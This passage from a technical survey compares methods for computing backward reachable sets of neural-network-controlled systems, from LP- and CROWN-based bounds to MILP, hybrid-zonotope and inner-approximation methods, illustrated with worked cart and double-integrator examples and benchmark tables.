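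The uniform versions use the coarsest grid that could prove the quadrotor safe. Together, the two software changes make the check 2.8 times faster, and guided splitting makes it another 49 times faster. However, the first backward set already lay inside the obstacle, so this test shows little about how error builds up over several steps in six dimensions.

### The error that fine splitting leaves

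Some error remains even with a 100 by 100 grid, because trajectories can pass through corners of the stored boxes. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) traces this error to how the program reuses its bounds. The program has tight bounds on each small piece for the step it is computing, but for the rest of the trajectory it uses a single pair of affine bounds per step, which must hold over the whole box Oⱼ.

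For the steep cart, the one-step backprojection set consists of the intervals [−0.5, 0.5] and [1.5, 2.5], and the box around them is [−0.5, 2.5]. This box includes position 1, from which the cart moves to 0 and misses the damaged stretch. But the network outputs 1 at position 0 and −1 at position 2.5, so any affine upper bound that holds over the box is at least 0.2 at position 1. An input of 0.2 would take the cart from 1 to 1.2, which is on the damaged stretch. The program must therefore count position 1 as dangerous, and also position 0 two steps ahead, because the cart moves from 0 to 1. Using finer pieces around 0 does not help, because the loose bound is at 1.

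A better-fitting shape alone does not remove this error. Rober and colleagues replaced the boxes with rectangles that could rotate to fit the set, but the error still levelled off above zero with up to 100 guided pieces.

### Splitting the target as well

HyBReach-LP+ also cuts the target into pieces and runs the backward computation separately for each one. A small piece of the target usually has small backprojection sets, so the boxes Oⱼ shrink and the network bounds over them become tighter. The final set for each step is the union of the boxes from all the runs.

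Splitting only the target performed worst in their tests, because the control limits keep the backreachable box large however small the target is. In the hand-worked double integrator, for example, the network reaches position 4.5 and velocity 0 from only one state. Yet even if that single point is the whole target, its backreachable box has an area of 2. The program therefore needs cuts in both places, and the number of LPs becomes

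2 × state variables × pieces per backreachable box × pieces of the target × steps

The extra factor need not increase the total computation, because each run can use fewer pieces. Rober and colleagues compared an undivided target with 144 pieces per backreachable box against a 4 by 4 target with nine pieces per box. Both require 2,880 LPs over five steps. The error with the undivided target had reached the lowest level achievable without dividing the target, while the 4 by 4 target brought it close to zero. A 2 by 2 target also reached a limit, though a lower one than the undivided target. Averaged over five randomly placed targets, splitting both the target and the backreachable boxes gave nearly ten times less error than splitting either alone in the same computing time.

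These results come from a system with two state variables, and the number of cells in a uniform grid over the target grows exponentially with dimension. The strategy also depends on small targets having small backprojection sets, which is not the case when the closed loop merges distant states. For example, the steep cart reaches position 0.7 from −0.3, 0.3 and 1.7. Even if the target is only the point 0.7, the one-step box includes position 1, and no affine bounds over that box can rule out reaching the target from there.

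### Using each result as the next region

Splitting multiplies the number of subproblems. DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, instead uses each result to shrink the region and then bounds the closed loop again. For a target defined by the inequalities Hy ≤ h, one backward step works as follows:

1. Take the backreachable box as the first region R.
2. Run CROWN on the closed loop to find a matrix M and a vector m such that Mx + m ≤ H·f(x, π(x)) for every state x in R.
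3. A state that reaches the target satisfies H·f(x, π(x)) ≤ h, and therefore also Mx ≤ h − m. Add these inequalities to those that define R.
4. Return to step 2 with the smaller region.

Each round only adds inequalities to R, so R never becomes looser. Every state that reaches the target satisfies the new inequalities, so R still contains all the dangerous states and is a valid outer approximation after every round. The program can therefore stop whenever further rounds no longer help.

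In the double integrator example worked by hand, the first round reduces D₁ to a five-sided polygon with an area of 1.76. Both neurons are off throughout this polygon, so CROWN's bounds there are exact, and the second round returns the exact parallelogram. The loop doesn't always produce the exact set. For the steep cart, R must include the gap because it is always convex, so it can never be smaller than [−0.5, 2.5].

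Step 3 produces a polytope without solving any LPs, and its sides follow from the sides of the target, so their directions don't have to be chosen. However, standard CROWN bounds a network over a box, and drawing a box around R would bring back some of the states that DRIP has removed. Everett and colleagues avoid this by describing each state in R as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. An extra linear layer in front of the closed loop turns the weights into a state, and CROWN bounds the extended network over all possible weights. This is easy because a linear function of such weights takes its minimum at a single corner.

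On the double integrator with the ten-neuron controller, DRIP's final error after five steps was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, at a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. Both the loop and the polytopes contributed. With boxes, running more than five rounds brought no improvement, while with polytopes, five rounds made the first three backward sets almost exact. The factor of 371 overstates the advance over the best LP methods, because BReach-LP is the loosest of these methods and because Everett and colleagues measured error against the area of the true set, which a box can match only if the set is itself a box.

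DRIP can also be combined with splitting. In the ground-robot proof from the last section, Everett and colleagues split the obstacle into four cells, compared with 16 in earlier work.

That proof needed only one backward step. Over several steps, the polytope from one step becomes the target for the next, and every round adds as many inequalities as that target has. With two state variables and five rounds per step, there can be 24 inequalities after the first step and 15,624 after the fifth. Finding the corners of such polytopes also becomes computationally demanding in higher dimensions. If this becomes a problem, Everett and colleagues suggest enclosing the result in a simpler shape at each step, though their examples did not need it. They also offer a variant, DRIP-HPoly, which avoids computing corners by bounding the closed loop over a box around the polytope. DRIP assumes a linear plant,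 and a later tool, DRiPy, extends it to nonlinear ones.

### Including the target in the bounds

All the methods so far compute each hidden neuron's range from a region of states. The target also restricts these ranges, because only the states that reach it matter. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, give a small example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x between −2 and 2. Suppose the target is an output between 1 and 1.02. The limits on x alone allow the first neuron's input to be anything from −2 to 2, while the target and the layer after the neuron alone allow anything up to 1.02. Together, the constraints leave only the range from 0 to 0.01, because the output is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 when x is positive.

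Their algorithm, INVPROP, makes use of such restrictions without an LP solver. Let F(x) be the closed loop's next state and call a state dangerous if HF(x) ≤ h. To find one side of the outer approximation, the program needs a lower limit on cᵀx over all dangerous states, where the vector c sets the direction of that side. For any vector γ whose entries are all at least zero,

min cᵀx over dangerous x ≥ min [cᵀx + γᵀ(HF(x) − h)] over all x in X

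The inequality holds because the added term is zero or negative for a dangerous state and the minimum on the right covers more states. The vector γ sets the penalty for missing the target. The target is no longer a constraint on the right-hand side, so the program can bound the expression as CROWN does.

Every γ gives a valid limit, so the program can improve γ by gradient ascent and stop at any time. It also adjusts the slope of the lower line for each undecided ReLU, whereas CROWN fixes that slope at 0 or 1. With γ = 0, the target has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation. Kotha and colleagues derive the same formula by taking the Lagrangian dual of an LP that replaces the graph of each undecided ReLU with a triangle.

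The first cart, with π(x) = 1 − ½ ReLU(x), shows the calculation. Between −4 and 4, the ReLU is at most (x + 4)/2, so the next position, F(x), is at least 0.75x. A dangerous position has F(x) ≤ 1.5. With a price of 4/3, every dangerous x therefore satisfies

x ≤ x + (4/3)(1.5 − F(x)) ≤ x + (4/3)(1.5 − 0.75x) = 2

A similar calculation shows that x is at least −0.5. Over the smaller range from −0.5 to 2, the ReLU's upper line is tighter, and repeating the calculation lowers the right-hand end to 1.17, then 1.04, then 1.01. It approaches 1, the true end of the backprojection set.

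The cart's only neuron receives the position itself, so here the rounds do the same as DRIP's loop. In larger networks, INVPROP also uses the target to tighten the range of every hidden neuron. It works from the last layer to the first and then starts again, because any new range may help tighten the others. On a ten-step problem, this repetition narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by a factor of about 100 and reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of about 10,000.

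To go back several steps, INVPROP chains copies of the closed loop into one deep network, with 21 layers for ten steps of the double integrator. It bounds every neuron with respect to the original target, so error from approximating one step cannot carry over to the next. DRIP instead uses the approximation from the previous step.

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP on the double integrator over ten steps and on the quadrotor over one. They measured the double integrator's sets relative to the true set, and the quadrotor's sets by volume in the three position variables.

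| System and method | Size of the outer approximation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ReBReach-LP with splitting | 4,021 times the true set | 42.9 |
| Double integrator, INVPROP without splitting | 1.46 times the true set | 17.9 |
| Quadrotor, ReBReach-LP without splitting | 64 | 11.8 |
| Quadrotor, ReBReach-LP with 15,625 pieces | 0.064 | 662 |
| Quadrotor, INVPROP without splitting | 0.0000249 | 214 |

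Part of INVPROP's advantage over ReBReach-LP on the double integrator comes from using polygons with up to 40 sides, while ReBReach-LP used boxes. On the quadrotor, both methods produced boxes, so the improvement there comes from the bounds. Kotha and colleagues report an improvement by a factor of 257, but the volumes they list imply about 2,570. The speed comparison is less informative because the ReBReach-LP run did not use guided splitting, which had made HyBReach-LP 49 times faster on a similar quadrotor problem. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out of the comparison because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps, but they report that INVPROP's bounds were also tighter than DRIP's in preliminary experiments.

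INVPROP's running time grows with the square of the network's depth if it refines every layer, and chaining more steps makes the network deeper. Using the target only in the layers closest to the output can limit the running time. Kotha and colleagues did this for an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons and verified 54 of 116 difficult cases, compared with 48 without INVPROP. They expect boxes to remain the practical choice for systems with many state variables, because complicated shapes need bounds in too many directions.

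### Controllers with polynomial activation functions

An engineer who has not yet trained the controller can also choose activation functions that are easier to bound. BernBRS, by Albool and Shoukry, analyses networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form. On an interval from l to u, such a polynomial of degree n is

q(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z)

where Bᵢ(z) is the binomial coefficient "n choose i" times (z − l)ⁱ(u − z)ⁿ⁻ⁱ/(u − l)ⁿ. The functions Bᵢ are never negative on the interval and always add up to one. The value q(z) is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. This gives the neuron's range without any search for the curve's peaks.

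For example, the polynomial z² between −1 and 1 has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which give a range from −1 to 1, although the true range is from 0 to 1. If the program computes separate coefficients for the two halves of the interval, it gets 1, 0, 0 for the left half and 0, 0, 1 for the right, and the range becomes exact.

To relax a neuron, BernBRS draws two parallel lines with the same slope as the chord joining the curve's ends. It subtracts a line of that slope from the polynomial, and the smallest and largest coefficients of the remainder give the heights of the two lines. If the coefficients are computed on each half of the interval, the lines around z² are 1 apart on the interval from −1 to 1 and 0.25 apart on the interval from 0 to 1. In general, halving a neuron's interval cuts the gap between its lines to about a quarter.

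Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the network's output is the same throughout a region. The gap is also exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions, where each neuron contributes the distance between its lines times the output's sensitivity to that neuron. BernBRS uses these contributions to choose its splits. In one run, it produces an outer approximation from the lower bounds on the output and an inner approximation from the upper bounds.

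Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, to find which images near a test image the network classifies with an above-median margin. For comparison, they adapted the CROWN-based method of Rober and colleagues to Bernstein networks and added an inner approximation. In the same computing time, the adapted method produced no inner set in any of 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the entire input box. That method can only cut the input box, and a few thousand cuts achieve little when a network has hundreds of inputs or more. BernBRS's inner sets covered between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network, but for some of the largest networks its outer set was also almost the entire box.

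The control example is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and a controller of 128 neurons. In 50 test runs the robot fell eight times, and Albool and Shoukry analysed five of the falls. They replaced the simulator with a linear model at each step of the recorded trajectory, then computed which states near that trajectory lead to a fall up to 20 steps (one second) later. At 20 steps, the combined network has 40 layers. The results are proven only for the linear models. Albool and Shoukry note that the simulated robot can behave differently over longer horizons, for instance if a foot touches the ground at a different moment.

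The controller must have Bernstein activation functions, which rules out the ReLU controllers in the other examples of this section. An engineer can train a Bernstein network from the start, as Albool and Shoukry did for HalfCheetah, or train one to imitate an existing network, as they did for part of a small language model. That copy made the same prediction as the original on 99.2% of the test sentences. A proof about a copy of a controller would not cover the states in which the original behaves differently, so the copy would have to replace the original in the vehicle.

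## Nonlinear plants and mixed-integer programs

The next state of a pendulum or a turning car depends on sines, products or powers of the state variables. For such a plant, the requirement that f(x, u) lies in the target isn't a linear constraint, so the linear programs of the last two sections don't apply. Even the backreachable set, which doesn't depend on the network, can have a curved outline, so a program can only bound it.

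BReach-MILP, which Rober and colleagues introduced alongside HyBReach-LP, relaxes the plant and keeps the network exact, the reverse of BReach-LP. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant's dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds. ReLUs are already piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe the whole closed loop.

### Enclosing a curve between straight lines

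BReach-MILP takes its bounds on the plant from a method that Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, developed for forward analysis. OVERT first breaks the plant's rule into functions of one variable. For example, it rewrites sin(x² + y − log z) as

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃

Only the square, the logarithm and the sine are nonlinear, and each has a single input. OVERT rewrites a product xy as exp(log x + log y). The logarithm is defined only for positive inputs, so OVERT first shifts and rescales both variables to range from a small positive number ξ to 1 + ξ. The original product is then a constant times the product of the rescaled variables, plus linear terms.

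Next, OVERT bounds each one-variable function with tangents and secants (straight lines between two points of the curve), much as CROWN does for tanh. OVERT splits the range of the input where the curvature changes sign, divides each part into n pieces and places the breakpoints so that the area between bound and curve is as small as possible. For secants, the best breakpoints satisfy

e′(xᵢ) = (e(xᵢ₊₁) − e(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

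so the slope of the curve e at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining its two neighbours. For x² this means equal spacing, and doubling the number of pieces cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

OVERT finds the breakpoints numerically, but a small error in their positions only loosens the bound, because any secant of a convex function is a valid upper bound. It also moves each bound away from the curve by a small margin ε to guard against rounding errors. Using more pieces tightens the enclosure but makes the MILP larger, because encoding the extra bends takes more binary variables.

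### One binary variable per neuron

To encode the network, Rober and colleagues use constraints from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive. The constraints are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ h·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

a = 0 or 1

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be zero, and the second then requires z to be at most zero. Together, these two cases describe the ReLU exactly. As with hybrid zonotopes, only neurons that can switch between the two cases within the region need a binary variable.

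A solver starts by letting every binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. For a single neuron, this relaxation gives the triangle around the ReLU's graph that INVPROP also uses. The solver then fixes one a to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, solves both relaxations, and drops any branch that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. Looser relaxations leave more branches to explore.

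The relaxation can be loose even for one neuron, because the triangle depends only on z, not on the individual inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's true output is 0, and the tightest convex relaxation over both inputs also gives 0. The relaxed constraints above allow any output up to 0.25.

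Solving time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because small changes to an image leave a large fraction of the neurons always on or always off. In one test, when they computed the neurons' ranges over all possible images instead of only those close to the image they were checking, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A backward set usually covers a much larger share of the network's inputs than small changes to one image do, so results for large image classifiers do not carry over to controllers of the same size.

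### BReach-MILP step by step

One backward step goes as follows:

1. Enclose the plant over the whole operating region X and the control limits U. The program does this only once.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some input in U can lead to the target under the enclosed plant. These values define a box D₁ around the backreachable set.
3. Compute a new enclosure of the plant over D₁.
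4. Add the exact encoding of the network, require x to lie in D₁, and find the smallest and largest value of each variable again. These values define the outer approximation O₁.

To go back further, the program treats O₁ as the target and repeats the procedure from the second step. With n state variables, each backward step requires solving 4n MILPs, half of them for the backreachable box.

The new enclosure in the third step can be much tighter than the original. Suppose the cart's track now slopes, so that the cart also rolls x²/16 to the right in each step:

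x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + x(t)²/16

The controller is again π(x) = 1 − ½ ReLU(x), and the damaged stretch is still [0.5, 1.5]. We bound x² above by a secant and below by the tangent at the middle of the region.

| Computation | Lower and upper bound on x² | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the backreachable set | 0 and 16 | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| Outer approximation with the old enclosure | 0 and 16 | [−1.5, 1] |
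| Outer approximation with the new enclosure | x − 0.25 and x + 3.75 | [−0.69, 0.92] |
| Exact backprojection set | none needed | [−0.52, 0.90] |

The remaining error comes entirely from the enclosure of x², since the network's encoding is exact and the true set is a single interval. With several state variables, the box also adds error, and in BReach-MILP this error accumulates because every step is concrete.

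A symbolic computation avoids some of this build-up, but each step adds another copy of the plant's and network's binary variables to the same MILP. Rober and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid as well, with a symbolic step after every third concrete step. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, but they still loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less box-shaped.

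### A fault in the robot's heading

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a ground robot that has to avoid a square obstacle. The robot's state is its position, and a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons chooses its speed v and heading θ:

next horizontal position = pₓ + v cos θ

next vertical position = p_y + v sin θ

The obstacle extends one unit in each direction from the origin, and the robot starts within half a unit of (−5, 0) in each coordinate. None of the backward boxes for nine steps touched the starting positions, which proved that the robot could not hit the obstacle within those steps.

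In a linear version of the problem, the boxes had stayed close to the obstacle because the controller steers away from it. Here they unexpectedly moved farther to the right with every step, suggesting that a robot to the right of the obstacle could turn back and drive into it. Outer approximations can drift like this through error alone, so Rober and colleagues simulated the system from states sampled from the first box. Some of the states near the horizontal axis did lead into the obstacle.

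They traced the fault to how the network represents angles. The network outputs headings from 0 to 2π, and both ends of this range point right. To the right of the obstacle, the robot should drive away to the right, so the training data had headings near 0 just above the axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between these positions it has to output π, which points left, straight at the obstacle.

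A robot at (1.5, 0) with a speed of 1 hits the obstacle on the next step if its heading is between 2π/3 and 4π/3, a third of the full range. If the network's output changes evenly across the band between the two correct headings, a third of that band is dangerous, however narrow it is. Random simulation can easily miss a narrow band.

The safety proof is correct, but it depends on the range of angles the designers chose for headings. Rober and colleagues point out that with headings from −π to π, the fault would appear on the left of the obstacle. The backward sets would then extend left to the starting positions, and the system would be unsafe. The network in the linear version outputs horizontal and vertical velocities, which do not jump when the heading passes through a full turn. Bak and Tran suspected a similar jump in ACAS Xu, but in the network's input.

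### Refining the region without control limits

BReach-MILP needs control limits to find its first box. If the limits are loose or unknown, the box is large, and the program has to enclose the plant over a large region. DRiPy, from Akinwande and colleagues' paper on FaBRIC, doesn't need control limits because it includes the exact network from the start. Like DRIP, it uses each result as the region for the next round, but it applies this idea to nonlinear plants.

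For a one-step set, DRiPy finds the minimum and maximum of each state variable xᵢ subject to

x′ = x + (y + π(x) + ε)·δ

y within the enclosure of the plant's rate of change g(x)

ε in E, x′ in T, x in D

where ε is the disturbance, δ is the length of a time step and x′ is the next state. The region D starts as the whole operating domain. The resulting box becomes the new D, and the program encloses the plant again over this smaller region and repeats the calculation. In the published tests, it stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round shrank the volume by less than about 1%.

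As with DRIP, the result is valid after every round. For the cart on the sloping track, starting from [−4, 4] and again using one line on each side of x², the first four rounds give

[−1.5, 1], [−0.61, 1], [−0.53, 0.96], [−0.52, 0.95]

The left end is now correct to two decimals because the upper line touches the curve at both ends of the region. The right end is still about 0.05 too high because the lower line touches the curve only in the middle. Further rounds barely reduce this error, so closing the gap requires using more pieces or splitting the region.

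DRiPy bounds the plant with polyhedral enclosures, which handle functions of several variables directly. For a function of two variables, it divides the plane into triangles with corners at chosen points and assigns each corner a lower and an upper value. Inside each triangle, it interpolates both values linearly, and the function must lie between the two results. With more variables, the triangles are replaced by simplices, their higher-dimensional equivalents. The MILP selects the simplex that contains the state.

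To reduce error from the intermediate boxes, DRiPy can also solve several steps at once, with a copy of the plant and network for each. The two-step problem in the paper places both the starting state and its successor in the same region D, so shrinking D to the box found for the starting states alone could exclude dangerous trajectories. For example, on the original flat track the cart moves from −0.5 to 0.5 and then to 1.25, on the damaged stretch. Its two-step backprojection set is [−1.5, 0], which excludes the intermediate position 0.5, so using this interval as D would wrongly discard the start at −0.5 in the next round. Akinwande and colleagues also describe a hybrid that avoids this problem by first running concrete steps and then using the box for each step as that step's region.

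### DRiPy against the older method

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, which they call HyBReach-MILP. They used three systems and trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each:

- TORA is a cart with four state variables and a single nonlinear term, 0.1 sin(x₃). Its controllers have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons each.
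- The unicycle is a simplified car with four state variables: two for position, one for steering angle and one for speed. Its controllers have one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons.
- Attitude control concerns a rotating aircraft with three variables for orientation and three for rotation rates. The controllers have three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons each.

Both tools computed five symbolic steps back from the unsafe set. The ranges below cover the three controllers.

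| System | Method | Time (s) | Volume of the outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | HyBReach-MILP | 1.1–1.4 | 0.14 |
| TORA | DRiPy without refinement | 1.6–2.6 | 0.16–0.17 |
| TORA | DRiPy with refinement | 5.2–6.7 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | HyBReach-MILP | 4,740–5,501 | 1,700–1,840 |
| Unicycle | DRiPy without refinement | 55–101 | 151 |
| Unicycle | DRiPy with refinement | 125–1,898 | 40–42 |
| Attitude control | HyBReach-MILP | 1,872–2,257 | 373,000 |
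| Attitude control | DRiPy without refinement | 78–146 | 25,700 |
| Attitude control | DRiPy with refinement | 627–1,166 | 125 |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest and gave a smaller set than DRiPy did without refinement. Akinwande and colleagues expected the smaller set because HyBReach-MILP represents the nonlinear terms more precisely. With refinement, DRiPy gave a set about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's but took around five times as long.

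On the harder systems, DRiPy with refinement was faster and produced tighter sets, over 40 times smaller for the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller for attitude control. Refinement accounts for a factor of less than four of this reduction for the unicycle but about 200 for attitude control.

Part of this gap arises because HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit of 900 seconds per solver call on the harder systems. A solver that stops early can still return a proven bound on the optimal value, and using this bound keeps the outer set valid but makes it larger. For attitude control, Akinwande and colleagues also had to give HyBReach-MILP a coarser enclosure of the plant than DRiPy used, because it otherwise timed out. The factor of 2,900 therefore compares the tools under this time limit and does not measure how tight HyBReach-MILP's sets would be if its solver could finish.

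Controllers with more neurons did not always take longer. With refinement, the unicycle's medium controller took 125 seconds, while the small one took 1,898 seconds because it needed far more rounds.

The volumes also don't show how close DRiPy's sets are to the true sets. For attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's set fills about 63% of the operating domain, so it rules out little. DRiPy's refined set fills only about 0.02%, but it is still roughly 290,000 times larger than the unsafe set, equivalent to a factor of about eight in each of the six dimensions. Some of this growth may be present in the true set, and comparing DRiPy's set with simulated trajectories, as Rober and colleagues did for the double integrator, would show how much.

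The published unicycle settings are also inconsistent, because they limit the speed in the operating domain to between −1 and 1 but start the car at a speed of about 1.5. If this is not a misprint, the initial set lies outside the domain and would pass any backward safety check restricted to that domain, even if the car is unsafe. The comparison of volumes does not depend on the initial set.

### Hybrid zonotopes for nonlinear plants

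BReach-MILP and DRiPy both return boxes, which lose the shape of the backprojection set. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, avoid this by extending their exact method for linear plants. In addition to the hybrid zonotope of pairs (x, π(x)), they build one that contains every triple (x, u, f(x, u)) of the plant. They then combine both with the target to compute, again in closed form, a hybrid zonotope that contains the backprojection set.

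The enclosure of the plant can come from OVERT or from special ordered sets, an older optimisation technique that joins points on the curve with straight lines and adds the same error margin everywhere. OVERT's margin varies along the curve, which usually gives a tighter set but a longer description. With ten breakpoints, a one-variable function takes the following numbers of generators and constraints.

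| Enclosure | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special ordered sets | 22 | 9 | 14 |
| OVERT | 36 | 9 | 20 |

Each refinement pass computes the sets for the whole horizon. The first pass encloses the plant over the full operating region. For each step, the program then finds the range of every state variable and control input that appears in a nonlinear term, which takes two MILPs per variable. The next pass encloses the plant over these ranges. The ranges form a box at each step, which the program uses only to determine where to enclose the plant. It doesn't replace the sets with boxes, so no error from boxing accumulates across steps.

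Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator:

x₁(t+1) = x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂(t+1) = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u

The only term to enclose is x₁³, and the ReLU controller has hidden layers of ten and five neurons. One refinement pass removed much of the error in the five-step set, and further passes did not improve it. As expected, OVERT gave tighter sets than special ordered sets did. The size of the set description grew linearly over the eight steps computed, but each step adds at least 24 binary generators, 15 for the neurons and nine for the cubic term. Checking whether a five-step set overlaps the initial set can therefore mean solving a MILP with 120 binary variables.

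In a second test, they used a controller with two hidden layers of five tanh neurons. The tanh curve is not piecewise linear, so they enclosed it with OVERT using seven breakpoints, which again made the network a source of error. The computed sets still contained all the sampled states that reach the target, as the theory guarantees. One refinement pass was again enough.

Both tests have two state variables and one nonlinear term. Neither includes a comparison with BReach-MILP, although OVERT can handle powers such as x₁³. The tests show that the sets can follow curved shapes that a box would miss, but they don't show whether a solver could still check those sets for a larger plant like the six-state aircraft.

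## Computing states guaranteed to reach a goal

Proving that a system reaches a goal requires an inner approximation, which is harder to compute than the outer boxes in the last section.

Each side of an outer box comes from its own optimisation problem, and an error that enlarges the box leaves it valid. This method cannot produce an inner box, because the smallest and largest values of each variable do not determine which states between them belong to the true set, and a single state that misses the goal makes the whole box invalid. Loose bounds on the network or the plant are also a bigger problem for inner boxes. A state counts only if every successor that the bounds allow is in the goal, so the computed set can be empty.

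The steep cart, with π(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1), shows the difficulty. Suppose a charging pad covers [0.5, 1.5]. The cart reaches it in one step from [−0.5, 0.5] and from [1.5, 2.5], so the tightest outer box is [−0.5, 2.5]. From the centre of that box, 1, the cart moves to 0 and misses the pad. Shrinking the box around its centre therefore never gives a valid inner set, because every smaller box still contains 1. With more variables, the true set can also be curved or hollow, and even the largest box inside it may cover only a small part of it.

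### A formula for one step

For linear plants, Everett and colleagues found a way to compute an inner approximation that needs no solver in its last step. Like BReach-LP, it starts with a box D₁ around the backreachable set and affine bounds on the network over that box. It then keeps the states from which every control input between the bounds leads to the goal, which is also a box.

Suppose the system has one control input. If increasing the input increases a state variable's next value, the upper bound on the input gives the largest next value and the lower bound gives the smallest. If increasing the input decreases the next value, the lower bound gives the largest and the upper bound the smallest. Both extremes are affine in the current state, so requiring them to stay within the goal's limits gives two linear inequalities per variable. Together with the sides of D₁, these inequalities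 define a polytope inside the backprojection set.

The formula works because each inequality can have its own worst-case input. Computing an outer approximation requires a linear program to check whether a single input satisfies all the inequalities at once.

In the double integrator worked by hand earlier, the goal has positions from 4 to 5 and velocities from −0.5 to 0.5, and the input lies between −1 and −(p + 2v)/9. The inequalities are

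p + v − 0.5 ≥ 4

v − 1 ≥ −0.5

p + v − (p + 2v)/18 ≤ 5

v − (p + 2v)/9 ≤ 0.5

They define a four-sided polygon with an area of 0.57, inside the exact parallelogram with an area of 1.

For the steep cart, the formula gives only [1.75, 2.5] and misses the left-hand interval. Cutting D₁ into three equal pieces and bounding the network over each one recovers both intervals in full. The program can keep the union of the results, because a union of inner approximations is also an inner approximation.

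Everett and colleagues tested the formula on the double integrator with a ten-neuron controller. They divided the goal into a grid and computed a polytope for each cell. With a 2 by 2 grid, the result had clear gaps because for some cells no state satisfied the inequalities. Finer grids, up to 16 by 16, covered much more. A smaller cell has a smaller backreachable set and therefore tighter network bounds, which in this test outweighed the difficulty of fitting the whole range of possible successors inside it.

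The test went back only one step. The formula takes a box as its goal but returns a polytope, so to go back further, the program has to find a box inside the polytope or apply the same worst-case reasoning to each of the polytope's sides.

### Growing a ball until it meets a failure

For nonlinear plants, *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) borrows an idea from work on the robustness of image classifiers. To show that small changes to a picture of a cat cannot change its label, a program can search for the nearest image that the network labels differently. Every closer image is still labeled "cat", so the ball of closer images is an inner approximation of the label's preimage.

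BURNS does the same with states and a goal:

1. Simulate states from a chosen domain until one of them reaches the goal after exactly t steps.
2. Solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) for the nearest state from which the system might not be inside the goal after t steps.
3. Use the distance between the two states as the radius of a ball around the first.
4. Repeat from other simulated states and take the union of the balls.

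If distance is the largest difference in any one variable, the ball is a box with equal sides and the constraints stay linear. A state is outside the goal if it violates at least one of the goal's inequalities, and the solver selects which one by setting binary variables.

Like BReach-MILP, BURNS encodes the network exactly and encloses the plant between piecewise-linear bounds. These bounds allow each state's true successor and some false ones. The solver may therefore find a failure that cannot occur in the real system, which makes the ball smaller than necessary but never too large. Over-approximating the dynamics in this way under-approximates the backward set.

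For the steep cart, the ball around the starting point 0.2 is [−0.1, 0.5], because the nearest failures lie just beyond 0.5. Starting from −0.2 gives [−0.5, 0.1], and starting from 2 gives [1.5, 2.5]. Together, the three balls cover the exact set and exclude the gap between 0.5 and 1.5.

In a preprint of the paper, Sidrane and Tumova (2025) tested BURNS on a ground robot with two state variables and a controller with three layers of ten neurons. They went back seven steps and used random samples to estimate how much of the true set the balls covered.

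| Balls per step | Covered at step 1 | Covered at step 4 | Covered at step 7 | Covered over all steps | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 23% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 85% | 75% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 81% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 |

Sidrane and Tumova suggest that coverage falls as the number of steps grows because error from the plant's enclosure accumulates. The number of balls seems to matter more, since increasing it from five to 25 raised coverage at the seventh step from 34% to 80%.

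To verify a set of starting states, the preprint solves another MILP, which looks for a start outside every ball. If there is none, every start in the set reaches the goal, though possibly at different steps. The check took less than 0.1 seconds. For one starting region, it succeeded with 15 or 25 balls but not with five. For another, it failed at every setting. The preprint labels this second region unsafe, but a failed test with inner sets cannot establish that.

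The main limit is the horizon, because BURNS puts all t steps into one MILP. The seventh step alone took more than half of the total time. The shape of the balls is also likely to make thin regions hard to cover. A region one unit long and a hundredth of a unit wide takes a hundred equal-sided boxes, and the number grows quickly with more variables. Rescaling the variables helps only if the region lines up with the axes.

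### Fitting one box inside the outer box

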